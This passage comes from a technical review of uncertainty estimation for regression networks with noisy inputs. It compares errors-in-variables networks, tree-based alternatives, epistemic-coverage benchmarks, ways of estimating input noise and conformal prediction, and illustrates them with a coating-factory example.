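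The networks had 128 units in each hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Both kinds of network had almost the same RMSE on all four functions, and their total uncertainty covered close to 95% of the labels. For most test points, both predictions were closer to g(x) than to g(ζ), so the error came mainly from the input reading, not the fitted curve. The EiV network's coverage of the ground truth was far closer to 95% than the other network's on every function. Martin and Elster present these coverages in plots, not in a table.

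Martin and Elster also ran two checks on this result. One tested whether coverage was low only because the ordinary network had learned the wrong curve. They fitted a reference model, a Bayesian regression that was given σy and the form of the true function (a straight line for the linear data, for example) and estimated only the function's coefficients. It treated the readings as exact, and its coverage was also too low. A short calculation for the linear data shows why. With 400 training points, the uncertainty of the line is between 0.01 and 0.02, but the reading is typically off by 0.10, so the band covers the truth only about 20% of the time.

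The paper's appendix describes the reference model's uncertainty as the standard deviation of its prediction for a new label. That standard deviation would include σy, and the band would then cover the truth almost 100% of the time on the linear data. But Martin and Elster report low coverage, so they almost certainly left σy out of the band, as they did for the networks.

The reference model rules out a poor choice of function as the main cause of low coverage, but it does not show how good the EiV band is. A second reference model that is given the form of g and also accounts for input noise would have shown how wide a correct band has to be. Neither version of the paper includes one.

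In the other check, Martin and Elster compared actual with nominal coverage at levels from 0 to 1, because testing only at 95% could favor a band that is much too wide. Extra uncertainty raises coverage, but such a band can exceed 95% by at most 5 percentage points, while a band that is much too narrow can fall short by far more. The EiV network's coverage was substantially closer to the nominal value than the ordinary network's at every level, so its advantage does not depend on choosing 95%.

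These are still averages over inputs, so they could hide a missed peak. The error bars are also somewhat too small, because each of the ten runs used a random 80% of the same simulated data set, and any two training sets therefore shared about 80% of their points. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the differences are so large.

### Real data sets

The nine real data sets are standard tests for uncertainty methods and include concrete strength, power plant output and California house prices. Martin and Elster scaled every input to a standard deviation of 1 and assumed a noise level σx of 0.05 rather than measuring it.

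The two networks again had nearly the same RMSE and similar label coverage on eight of the nine data sets. The exception was a data set on naval propulsion. With σx = 0.05, the EiV network's RMSE was so high that Martin and Elster halved σx to 0.025, and even then the RMSE differed from the ordinary network's. The most likely explanation is that the inputs in this data set are much more precise than assumed, so spreading candidates around them discards information.

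The EiV network's band without output noise covered more of the labels than the non-EiV network's. Martin and Elster acknowledge that this doesn't show which band is better, because the ground truth is unknown.

The 2021 version had similar results for 1,599 Portuguese red wines, where the networks predicted a quality score from 11 chemical properties. When Martin and Elster assumed equal noise in inputs and outputs, the two networks made almost identical errors, but the EiV network's uncertainties were larger.

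### A tree-based model with the same pattern

In March 2026, McCoy and colleagues published an independent test with a different kind of model, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which predicts an outcome by summing the outputs of many small decision trees. Their version, meBART, also treats every true input as unknown. It alternates between updating the trees, given the current estimates of the true inputs, and updating those estimates, given the trees, the reading and the label. Like the EiV network, it requires a known σx.

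The main simulation used a standard test function with five inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. It compared five methods at input noise levels of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Although meBART and standard BART were about equally accurate on noisy inputs, meBART's 95% intervals had the coverage closest to 95% at all four noise levels. meBART also had the best CRPS for the outcome at three of the four levels, though BART's was close.

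This agrees with Martin and Elster's finding, but the two results may measure coverage of different targets. McCoy and colleagues do not state what their intervals should cover. The target is probably the function at a known input, because they introduce coverage as a replacement for a measure of how well each method recovers the true curve, and they distinguish intervals for the curve from wider intervals for new labels. Good coverage of that target means that meBART learned g well and estimated its uncertainty about g accurately. It does not establish that the interval covers g(ζ) when only a noisy reading of the input is available.

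McCoy and colleagues say the accuracy is similar because BART learns to predict from the reading, while meBART learns g. Their example is the function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If the reading is −0.2 and the label is 1, meBART predicts about −1 and BART about 0, so meBART's squared error is about 4 and BART's is about 1.

The general explanation is right, but the example illustrates it poorly. At the paper's noise levels, a reading of −0.2 comes from a true input above zero only 3% of the time. Ignoring output noise, always predicting −1 at that reading would give an average squared error of about 0.12, compared with 1 for always predicting 0. Predicting 0 is better than predicting −1 only when the reading is within about 0.07 of the jump, which may be why the loss in accuracy was small.

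The labels helped meBART locate the true inputs. In the one-dimensional simulations, its estimates of the true inputs had about 0.8 times the error of the raw readings. Without the labels, knowing the distribution of the true inputs would have given a factor of 0.95. However, meBART adds one unknown for each input of each training point and takes longer to run.

McCoy and colleagues also applied both models to medical data. They used gut bacteria diversity to predict how long the new cells took to begin producing blood in 375 stem cell transplant patients, and self-reported exercise to predict body mass index in 809 people. In both cases, the two models' mean squared errors differed by less than their standard errors, and meBART gave smoother curves with wider intervals. These datasets have no ground truth, so we cannot tell whether the extra width was correct.

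### Other studies with neural networks

No neural-network study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Martin and Elster's measurement of ground-truth coverage. Several have tested related questions.

An earlier paper, *DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024), tested whether two methods correctly estimate the size of the noise. The first is an ensemble of ten networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance. The second is evidential regression, in which a single network predicts the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. The data were either points on straight lines or simulated 32 × 32 pixel galaxy images, labelled with the sum of their pixel values. The noise was in either the inputs or the labels, at one of three levels, which makes 12 experiments per method.

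Both methods' uncertainty estimates increased with the noise. But the ensemble's estimate agreed with the true value in only seven of the 12 experiments, and evidential regression's in two. Both did worst on images with high input noise. An estimate counted as agreeing if the true value was within one standard deviation of the average estimate. That standard deviation measures how much the estimates varied between test points, so a method with erratic estimates can meet the criterion more easily.

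In the input-noise experiments, the labels had no noise, so each label equaled the ground truth, g(ζ). A band for the label is then also a band for the ground truth, and an ordinary network that estimates its noise from residuals needs no separate term for input noise. The EiV network's advantage depends on noise in both the inputs and the labels.

The image results may also look worse than they are. Nevin and colleagues calculated the correct uncertainty as 32σx, which is the error from simply summing all 1,024 noisy pixels. But their galaxies differed only in size, brightness and orientation, so a network could learn to ignore pixels that contain mostly noise and estimate the sum more precisely. An uncertainty estimate below 32σx could then be correct.

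Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich gave networks the noise level as an extra input, trained them on 1,000 points from a wave with growing amplitude, and then varied the stated noise. They report that the dropout network's uncertainty hardly changed, while the ensemble's increased. This is only weak evidence of a problem with Martin and Elster's method, which relies on dropout. A caption in the same paper, however, lists dropout among the most sensitive methods in this experiment. The description of the set-up also suggests that the networks received the original data points together with random numbers in place of the noise level. If the data points were clean, those numbers were irrelevant and ignoring them was correct. They also didn't measure how often the bands contain the truth.

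*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* reports the most thorough recent test of a neural errors-in-variables method, but it tests predictions, not uncertainty bands. In one experiment, networks predicted the metal content of simulated stars from ten points of each star's spectrum, with 10% noise. The ordinary network's predictions had a slope of about 0.5 against the true values, so a very metal-poor star at −2 on the logarithmic scale would be predicted at about −1.5. LatentNN, the errors-in-variables method, raised the slope to about 0.95 or higher. With only three spectral points, it raised the slope from 0.2 to 0.5.

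These figures somewhat favor LatentNN, because its penalty on large weights was tuned to maximize this slope on separate validation data, while the ordinary network's was tuned to minimize prediction error. The paper suggests dropout or variational inference for adding uncertainty estimates to LatentNN but does not try either.

Outside neural networks, Luo and colleagues report that their Wasserstein-type Gaussian processes had much better coverage and CRPS than standard ones when inputs were noisy. Their tests included simulated data, the calibration of a particle accelerator and the paths of drifting ocean buoys.

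### Known noise, small problems and one dropout method

In all their simulations, Martin and Elster gave the EiV network accurate information about the input noise, either the exact σx or a ratio of noise levels chosen with knowledge of the true values. They suggest testing what happens when σx is wrong or the noise is not normally distributed.

The thermometer example gives a rough idea of how non-normal noise affects coverage. If the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.1 but follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, most are smaller than under normal noise and a few are very large. When epistemic uncertainty is negligible, the 95% band then covers the ground truth 96% of the time, close to its nominal level. But the 50% band covers it 67% of the time, and the 99% band covers it only 98% of the time, so someone who needs a band that almost never fails would see twice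 as many misses as expected.

The problems were also small. Five of the six simulated functions have one input, and the other has five. EiV coverage fell to 79% on the five-input function, but that function is unusually wavy, so the low coverage may be due more to its shape than to the number of inputs. No test with a known ground truth had dozens of noisy inputs, as many real applications do.

Every network in both versions used dropout to estimate the epistemic part of the band. Martin and Elster chose dropout because it is easy to implement, but their method would also work with other approximations. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes from several benchmarks that ensembles consistently do better than approximate Bayesian methods, although the advantage is smaller once the individual networks are well calibrated.

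The choice of dropout rate matters more for the ordinary network than for the EiV network. If a different rate doubled the stated epistemic uncertainty in the running example without changing the predictions, coverage would rise from 30% to 56% for the ordinary band but only from 95% to 96% for the EiV band. The gap between the two networks therefore depends heavily on the dropout settings, and the gap of 19 percentage points on the Mexican hat at σx = 0.10 would not carry over to a network with a different dropout rate.

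## Comparing epistemic uncertainty between models

Higher coverage of the ground truth does not show that an EiV network estimates epistemic uncertainty better than an ordinary network, because only the EiV band includes input-noise variance. In the running example, both networks correctly estimate the epistemic standard deviation as 0.02, yet coverage is 95% for the EiV network and 30% for the ordinary one.

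Epistemic uncertainty contributes little to the EiV band in this example. Setting it to zero would reduce the band's standard deviation from 0.102 to 0.100 and coverage from 95% to 94.5%. High coverage with noisy inputs is therefore not evidence that the epistemic estimate is right. The ordinary band's low coverage does not show that its epistemic estimate is wrong either, because coverage would stay at 30% even with a perfect distribution over the weights.

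Martin and Elster's 2021 version compares the two networks on equal terms once, for the Mexican hat with σx = 0.07. They gave both trained networks the true input ζ instead of a noisy reading and plotted only the spread from dropout. The two epistemic bands had nearly the same width. The EiV band became clearly wider only when the networks received noisy readings and the EiV network drew candidate inputs.

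Equal widths do not show that either width is correct. Both networks had the same architecture and dropout rate, which probably made their spreads similar however they were trained. In theory, the EiV network's epistemic uncertainty should be slightly larger, because it estimates a harder quantity. Suppose g is a wave of unknown height and input noise reduces the height of the average labels to 88% of the true value. An ordinary network estimates the reduced height, while an EiV network has to divide by 0.88 to recover the true height, which makes its standard error 13% larger. If the noise left only 45% of the height, the standard error would be 2.2 times as large. The noise in the Mexican hat experiment lowers the peak from 1 to 0.89, so the expected difference should be hard to see in a plot.

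### What each comparison can establish

Without ground truth, comparing two models' epistemic bands shows only which band is wider. The wider band may better reflect the uncertainty caused by sparse data, or its model's dropout rate may be too high.

The percentage of labels inside an epistemic band has no correct value to aim for. In the running example, a perfect epistemic band covers 14% of labels. With a more precise gauge (σy = 0.05 instead of 0.2), the same band would cover 27%. Doubling the band's width would also raise the percentage from 14% to 27%, so treating a higher percentage as better favors bands that are too wide.

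Ground-truth coverage with exact inputs tests epistemic uncertainty, because the band should then contain no other variance. The training inputs have to be exact too. An ordinary network trained on noisy readings learns E[y|x] instead of g, so a researcher who gave it true inputs and checked its band against g would mistake an error in the band's position for an error in its width.

With noisy inputs, ground-truth coverage tests the whole band. That is what the engineer cares about, but it can't isolate the epistemic part.

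| Observation | Inference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With noisy inputs, the EiV band covers the ground truth more often | It is the better band for g(ζ) | Valid if its coverage is closer to 95%, not above it by more |
| The same | The EiV network's epistemic uncertainty is better | Does not follow |
| Given true inputs, both epistemic bands have the same width | Both widths are correct | Does not follow |
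| One epistemic band is wider | It is more reliable | Does not follow |
| One epistemic band contains more labels | It is closer to the right width | Does not follow |
| With exact inputs in training and use, retrained networks cover g(x) 95% of the time at each input | The epistemic uncertainty is about the right size | Valid for that problem |

### Adding input noise only at prediction time

The EiV method trains the network with candidate inputs and draws candidates again for each prediction. Two tests can separate the effects of these steps. The first gives a trained ordinary network candidates drawn from N(x, σx²) at prediction time and computes the mean and standard deviation of the outputs as for an EiV network. The second gives an EiV-trained network only the reading x.

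For the running example the four combinations should give these coverages of the ground truth:

| | Reading x only | Candidates drawn from N(x, σx²) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30% | 95% |
| EiV training | 30% | 95% |

All of the gain comes from the prediction step. With a slope of 1, both kinds of training produce the same function away from the ends of the range, so the ordinary network lacks only the spread of the candidates.

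Curved functions are harder because the ordinary network already learns a flattened curve, and the candidate draws flatten it again. For the wave sin(4πζ) with σx = 0.04, the ordinary network learns 88% of the full height, and averaging over candidates reduces that to 78%. If epistemic uncertainty is negligible, this second flattening raises the typical error against the ground truth by only about 2%. Coverage would average about 95%, ranging from 92% at the steepest readings to 96% at the crests.

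With σx = 0.10, the ordinary network would learn only 45% of the wave's height, so its outputs would vary far too little across the candidates and coverage would be about 42%. An EiV network that had fully recovered g would reach about 96% coverage, although recovering g from such flattened data takes a great many training points. EiV training should therefore matter most where input noise flattens the function most.

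Neither version of Martin and Elster's paper reports this experiment, but it would take little work to run. The code they published for the final version trains the two kinds of network with separate scripts and evaluates them afterwards, so only the prediction step for the ordinary network would need changing.

### A benchmark with a known correct width

The table's last row needs a problem for which someone knows the right epistemic band. Schmähling and colleagues built such problems, with exact inputs, from functions of the form

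g(x) = γ1G1(x) + γ2G2(x) + … + γpGp(x)

The functions G can be as wiggly as the experimenter likes, but g is linear in the unknown coefficients γ. A network sees only inputs and labels. The reference model is a Bayesian regression that knows every G and the label noise σ, like the control in Martin and Elster's final version. With a flat prior on the coefficients, its variance for g(x) is

σ² G(x)ᵀ V G(x)

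where V is the inverse of the sum of G(xi)G(xi)ᵀ over the training inputs. For this model and prior, the Bayesian credible interval is also an exact confidence interval. If the experimenter repeatedly redraws the label noise, the 95% band covers g(x) 95% of the time at every x.

The reference variance, averaged over the training inputs, is σ²p/n, where p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of training points. A more complicated function G therefore doesn't widen the band unless it has more coefficients. A network, however, has to learn the function's shape from the data, so its errors generally grow as the function becomes more complicated.

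Schmähling and colleagues also proved that if a network's prediction at x is unbiased and its reported uncertainty is smaller than the reference model's, that uncertainty is also smaller than the network's own root-mean-squared error. Unbiased means that the prediction would equal g(x) on average over repeated label noise. The result follows from the Cramér–Rao inequality, a standard lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, because the prediction's variance cannot be smaller than the reference variance.

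The condition on bias exempts most networks, because penalties on large weights and a preference for smooth functions make them biased. A biased prediction can be more accurate than the reference if the bias is in the right direction. A band narrower than the reference's is therefore a reason to check coverage, but it doesn't prove that the network is overconfident.

In the first experiment, g was a sum of four sine waves with similar frequencies. The networks trained on 50 points between −4 and 4, with label noise of 0.75. This setup gives the reference model a typical uncertainty of about 0.21 at every frequency. Schmähling and colleagues compared three kinds of dropout with three kinds of 120-member ensemble, and retrained everything 50 times at each frequency.

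The networks' errors grew as the frequency rose, but the dropout spreads stayed almost constant or grew only slightly, so their coverage inside the training range fell well below 95%. Two of the ensembles did better. One trained its members on bootstrap resamples, and the other also trained them on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to provoke errors. Their bands widened along with the errors, and coverage stayed near 95% and then approached 100% at higher frequencies. Schmähling and colleagues also compared these bands with the reference and found them wider than necessary. A single reading of 100% would be weak evidence of this, since a correct 95% band has about an 8% chance of covering the truth in all 50 runs.

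The second experiment increased the number of inputs. Standard dropout had coverage of about 80%, while two variants that adjust the dropout rate during training had lower coverage as the number of inputs grew. The third experiment mapped coverage across two inputs. Dropout had poor coverage in some regions inside the training range, while the bootstrap ensemble's coverage fell well below 95% only outside that range.

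Outside the training range, the uncertainty bands of most deep-learning methods usually widened, but not enough to match the errors. Ensembles still had adequate coverage at one such input in the sine experiment, but no deep-learning method did in the experiment with more inputs. The reference model did not have this problem because it was given the form of the function, which makes it an unrealistically strong competitor there.

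### Newer tests of epistemic coverage

In *Ribbon*, Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a new method based on the Bayesian bootstrap, which refits the model many times, each time with new random weights on the training examples. Ribbon instead fits the network once and uses derivatives to estimate how each refit would have changed the predictions.

The function was sin(x), with label noise that increased away from zero. Each network had one hidden layer of ten units and trained on inputs between −π and π. Gibson and colleagues generated ten training sets and measured how often 90% epistemic bands contained sin(x) itself, without adding label noise to the bands:

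| Method | Inside training range | Between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 18% | 37% |
| Bootstrap with retraining | 74% | 61% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88% | 0% |
| Laplace approximation | 75% | 75% |
| Ribbon | 90% | 86% |
| Bayesian network, Monte Carlo sampling | 82% | 96% |

Inside the training range, dropout and ensembles rank in the opposite order from Schmähling and colleagues' result. This may be because networks with only ten hidden units learn similar curves even when they are initialized differently, and Gibson and colleagues warn against reading the ensemble's result as a general failure. Dropout's 0% coverage outside the training range agrees better with the earlier benchmark.

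Ribbon's coverage varied across the ten training sets with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the lead over dropout inside the range is only slightly larger than its standard error. Coverage also depends on a parameter, α, which sets the overall width of Ribbon's epistemic band. Quadrupling α roughly halves that width, which would reduce coverage from 90% to about 59%.

In their general recipe, Gibson and colleagues choose α so that bands including label noise cover the right share of validation labels. When label noise dominates, that share hardly depends on the epistemic part, as the running example showed, so the tuning may not determine α very precisely.

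In *E-PINNs*, Nair, Jacob and colleagues (2025) added a small second network, the epinet, to physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation as well as to fit data. The epinet takes a random input that makes the predictions vary. One test was plain regression on sin³(x) between −1 and 1, with 32 noisy labels. Nominal 95% bands from the epinet and from dropout contained the true function at every test point, while those from a Bayesian network contained it at 84% to 86% of them.

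Full coverage is weak evidence of the dropout bands' quality, because at a dropout rate of 20% they were about 3.4 to 3.5 wide on average, while the function only ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. The epinet's bands were much narrower, at 0.71 and 1.19 for the two noise levels. But the epinet had an advantage, because Nair and colleagues attached it to a base network trained without noise.

They also describe all of these bands as total uncertainty, not purely epistemic uncertainty. Coverage of the exact function is still a meaningful test of the bands, but it cannot show that one method's epistemic component is better than another's.

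### Dropout rate, prior and regularization

Nair and colleagues' results show how much the dropout rate can determine. Consider a network's last layer, which adds up the activations hj of its units multiplied by weights wj. If dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the output is

[p / (1 − p)] × Σ wj² hj²

According to the formula, raising the dropout rate p from 5% to 20% with the weights unchanged multiplies the standard deviation by 2.18. In the regression test, the dropout bands became 2.17 times as wide on average at both noise levels. The close match is probably partly luck, since the formula covers only one layer and predicts the widths in the differential-equation tests less well. Increasing the label noise from 0.3 to 0.5 made the dropout bands slightly narrower, but for a fixed design and a flat prior, the correct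 epistemic standard deviation would have grown by two-thirds.

Martin and Elster lowered the dropout rate from 0.5 in 2021 to 0.1 in the final version. By the same formula, this change alone would reduce the spread to a third of its size.

Comparing band widths can miss a large loss of coverage caused by a prior. Suppose g(x) = x, the inputs are exact and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a Bayesian regression estimates the slope from 400 labels with σy = 0.2. With a flat prior, the slope's standard deviation is 0.0173 and the 95% band has the right coverage. A normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the slope's standard deviation only to 0.0171, but it pulls the estimate 3% towards zero and coverage drops to 60%. A penalty on large weights acts like such a prior in a network, although its effect on the fitted function is harder to calculate.

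The approximation to the posterior also affects the estimated epistemic uncertainty. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) examines mean-field variational inference, which treats the uncertainties of a model's parameters as independent. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, this method gives each of them only 19% of its correct variance, and a 95% interval for either one contains its true value 61% of the time. These figures don't apply to dropout, which is a different variational approximation.

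Even an exact posterior can have the wrong width if the model is wrong. For example, if a regression assumes half the true noise variance, its 95% bands for the function cover the true function only 83% of the time.

Fan and colleagues' remedy is to fit the approximation to many bootstrap resamples and average the resulting distributions. This recovers the correct covariance in large samples only after an adjustment. Without it, the variance is twice what it should be when the model is correct and each resample is as large as the original data set.

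### Can anyone separate the two uncertainties?

Some researchers doubt that comparing epistemic estimates makes sense. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes the popular view that the two add up to predictive uncertainty, and objects to confusing a model's subjective uncertainty with its measured performance. In regression the variances do add up, by the law of total variance, but that identity describes the model's outputs and holds even when all the model's estimates are wrong.

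The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on how the problem is formulated. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating both uncertainties in classification, notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. For example, a second thermometer in the coating bath would reduce this uncertainty.

Other objections concern the estimates themselves. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which epistemic uncertainty collapsed as models grew, contrary to expectation. A researcher comparing a small network with a large one could mistake the large network's lower uncertainty for better knowledge.

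*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes an image classification experiment in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be separated, and recommends starting from the practical task instead of the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

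The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They generated artificial outcomes for the inputs of 13 real data sets, using known distributions over functions and known noise. This let them compute which functions remained plausible after training, and therefore how uncertain a learner should be. They could then check both aleatoric and epistemic estimates, whereas Nevin and colleagues could check only aleatoric estimates, using noise they had injected themselves.

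For squared error, they define the correct epistemic uncertainty of a prediction m(x) as

Var[g(x) | data] + (E[g(x) | data] − m(x))²

The first term is the spread of the plausible functions. The second, which they call the deployment gap, is the squared distance between the prediction and the average plausible function. A network that has smoothed away a peak has a large deployment gap there, even if its ensemble members all agree.

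Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and correct uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimates tracked the spread of plausible functions better than they tracked the full definition of epistemic uncertainty, so they tended to miss errors in the method's predictions.

These results also weaken the argument from correlation. Noisier labels make the function harder to learn, so epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should rise together to some extent. Their correct values had a rank correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was measured as the spread of plausible functions. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.50 for dropout and 0.36 for a standard ensemble, both close to the correct value. For one tree-based method, however, it was 1.00, so the two estimates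 ranked the inputs almost identically. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the entanglement is less severe, at least by this definition, than reported in a 2024 study led by Mucsányi, who is also an author of the new benchmark.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs was an unreliable substitute for this direct test. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. At first, the ranking of methods closely matched the one from the direct test. But once they selected red and white wines equally far from the training data, the agreement largely disappeared. The two methods that had done best on the direct test gave barely higher uncertainty for red wines, and ensembles ranked first.

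Methods did better when the artificial functions came from a prior similar to their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three families of priors. Regularization had a smaller effect than the slope example might suggest. For four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, strong weight decay brought at most half the improvement that spectral normalization did. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs, and it made no difference to the epistemic estimates of ensembles or dropout.

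These results concern rankings with exact inputs. Multiplying every epistemic standard deviation by ten leaves a rank correlation unchanged but makes a well-calibrated band far too wide, so a method could score well in this benchmark and still have poor coverage. The benchmark can help someone choose where to collect more data, but Schmähling and colleagues' test is more useful for checking whether a 95% band covers the ground truth 95% of the time.

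Even a rough separation is useful to the coating factory. In the running example, its EiV band has a standard deviation of 0.102. Collecting four times as much training data would reduce this to about 0.1005, and halving the thermometer's noise would reduce it to 0.054. The better thermometer would still be the better purchase if the epistemic standard deviation were 0.04 instead of 0.02.

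## Judging bands on real data, where the truth is unknown

A factory can hold back some of its records and measure how often a band for labels covers the labels in them. It can't measure how often a band covers the ground truth, because the records don't contain it.

The four partial substitutes for the unknown truth are, from strongest to weakest, precise reference measurements, repeated measurements, a simulation matched to the data, and a sensitivity analysis.

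### Precise reference measurements

The factory could cut open 100 finished parts and measure their coatings under a microscope. The network would still receive the ordinary thermometer readings, but the engineer would check its bands against the microscope's values instead of the gauge's.

The microscope's measurements can contain a small error and still be useful. In the running example, a correct EiV band covers 94.6% of reference values if their error has a standard deviation of 0.02, and 92% if it is 0.05. If the reference values come from the ordinary gauge, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2, the band covers 63%. Twenty parts would be enough to tell the two networks apart, since the ordinary band should cover about 6 of them and the EiV band about 19.

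This check assumes that the microscope has no systematic error, that the engineer chose the parts at random, and that parts coated at the same temperature have the same thickness. If their true thicknesses differ, the microscope measures g(ζ) plus the part's deviation from it, and the band has to allow for that deviation.

If the input can also be measured with a precise instrument, comparing those readings with the ordinary thermometer's gives σx directly and shows whether the errors are normal and whether they average zero. McCoy and colleagues cite such a comparison for the exercise questionnaire in their medical data. The questionnaire's answers correlated only moderately with measurements from movement sensors and heart-rate monitors.

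### Estimating σx from repeated measurements

Without a better thermometer, the factory can read the same bath twice. The true temperature cancels out of the difference d between the two readings, which has variance 2σx². With n baths, the estimate is therefore

σx² ≈ Σd² / (2n)

For example, here are five pairs of readings on the running example's scale:

| Bath | First reading | Second reading | d | d² |
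|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.0169 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.35 | −0.07 | 0.0049 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.95 | −0.18 | 0.0324 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.0289 |
| 5 | −0.88 | −0.81 | −0.07 | 0.0049 |

The squares add up to 0.088. Dividing by 10 gives 0.0088, so σx is about 0.094.

Five pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If the errors are normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.23. When input noise dominates and the slope is constant, a nominal 95% band based on five pairs has average coverage of only 89%. Replacing the factor 1.96 with 2.57, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, raises average coverage to 95%. With 50 pairs and an estimate of 0.1, the interval would be 0.084 to 0.124, and 1.96 would be close enough.

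The formula assumes that the two errors are independent and that the temperature stays the same between readings. The errors are not independent if most of the error comes from the probe's position in the bath and nobody moves the probe between readings. If the shared part of the error has a standard deviation of 0.087 and the independent part has one of 0.05, the total standard deviation is 0.1, but the estimate from the repeats is only 0.05.

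The opposite mistake is to count real changes as noise. In McCoy and colleagues' other medical example, the diversity of gut bacteria, two halves of one stool sample differ because of technical noise. Samples from different days also differ because the patient's diet has changed. The right choice of repeats depends on whether ζ stands for diversity on one day or over a longer period.

Repeated gauge readings can also replace the microscope. Averaging 16 independent readings of one part reduces the gauge's error from 0.2 to 0.05, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. Averaging would not remove a bias common to all the readings.

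If there is only one thermometer reading per bath but σy is known from the gauge, σx can be roughly estimated by subtraction. In the running example, subtracting 0.04 for the gauge and 0.0004 for epistemic uncertainty from the mean squared error of 0.0504 leaves 0.01. Dividing by the squared slope, which is 1 here, and taking the square root gives σx = 0.1. This method attributes every unexplained difference between parts to the thermometer, so the estimate will be too high if anything else affects the coating.

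### A simulation matched to the data

In a matched simulation, the engineer fits a function to the real data, treats it as the ground truth g, and generates new data from it with the estimated noise levels. The engineer can then easily count how often the bands cover g.

The simulated true inputs should have variance var(x) − σx², which is less than the variance of the readings because the readings already contain noise. Input noise has also already flattened an ordinary network's fitted curve. If the engineer uses that curve as g and adds input noise again, the average label will change less with the reading in the simulation than in the real data. The engineer could check for this by comparing average simulated and real labels at each reading, then make g steeper until they match.

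However, that comparison can't confirm σx, because different combinations of g, σx and σy can produce very similar data. An EiV network set to σx = 0.1 will show good coverage in a simulation that also uses 0.1, even if the factory's real thermometer is twice as noisy. Matched simulations are better for finding other faults, such as a network that flattens peaks or a dropout spread that is far too narrow.

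### What a wrong σx does

A sensitivity analysis repeats the training and prediction with several values of σx. In the running example, where the true value is 0.1, the results away from the ends of the range would be:

| Assumed σx | Stated uncertainty u | Width of 95% band | Coverage of the ground truth | RMSE against labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 30% | 0.2245 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.21 | 70% | 0.2245 |
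| 0.10 | 0.102 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.2245 |
| 0.15 | 0.151 | 0.59 | 99.6% | 0.2245 |
| 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.79 | 99.99% | 0.2245 |

RMSE stays the same because the function is a straight line. Candidates on either side of the reading cancel out, however widely they spread, so the prediction doesn't change.

On real data, the engineer couldn't fill in the coverage column and would see only that the band widens as the assumed noise increases. This is still useful if outside evidence limits σx. With the 50 pairs above, a band that assumes σx = 0.1 would cover the ground truth 89% of the time if the true σx were 0.124, and 98% if it were 0.084. If a part is thick enough to ship even with the wider band for 0.124, a better estimate of σx wouldn't change the decision.

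The analysis becomes harder with many inputs. A factory that also measures acidity and current would need an estimate for each instrument and have to vary each estimate separately.

### RMSE as a screen on the wine data

In their 2021 version, Martin and Elster had no repeated measurements for the red wines, so they used RMSE to narrow down the noise level. They trained networks with several values of the Deming factor δ, the assumed ratio of input to output noise, and plotted the average test RMSE over 20 training runs for each value. They did the same for a data set of Boston house prices.

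For the wines, they suggested that δ = 0.6 might be a good choice because its RMSE was relatively small. Setting δ = 1, meaning equal noise in inputs and outputs, gave an RMSE only slightly worse than the ordinary network's. They recommended using the plot to rule out values of δ that are needlessly small or so large that the network fits badly.

Ruling out large values of δ makes sense, since they gave a high RMSE on the naval propulsion data. There is less reason to rule out small values, because an ordinary network, with δ = 0, can predict the average label as well as any EiV network. If a moderate δ gives a lower RMSE, the added noise may simply have reduced overfitting, which would happen even if the inputs were exact.

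The lowest point of the curve also cannot identify the right δ. In the running example, RMSE is the same for δ = 0.6 and δ = 1, but the implied scatter from the thermometer, σx, would be 0.115 in the first case and 0.158 in the second, so the second band would be 36% wider. Martin and Elster warn against judging a model by RMSE alone, because a slightly worse RMSE can come with much better coverage, as it did on their function with five inputs.

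### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of a band from errors on held-out data, without a model of the noise. In its simplest form, called split conformal prediction, the steps for a 95% band are:

1. Train the network, keeping n pairs (x, y) aside for calibration.
2. For each calibration pair, compute the score |y − m(x)| / u(x), the error in units of the stated uncertainty.
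3. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With 99 pairs, it is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new reading x, use the band m(x) ± q u(x).

The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the calibration pairs and the new pair carries no information. The new pair's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives this standard proof. The proof doesn't require normal errors or a good network, and it also applies to noisy inputs, because pairs of noisy readings and labels can be exchangeable too.

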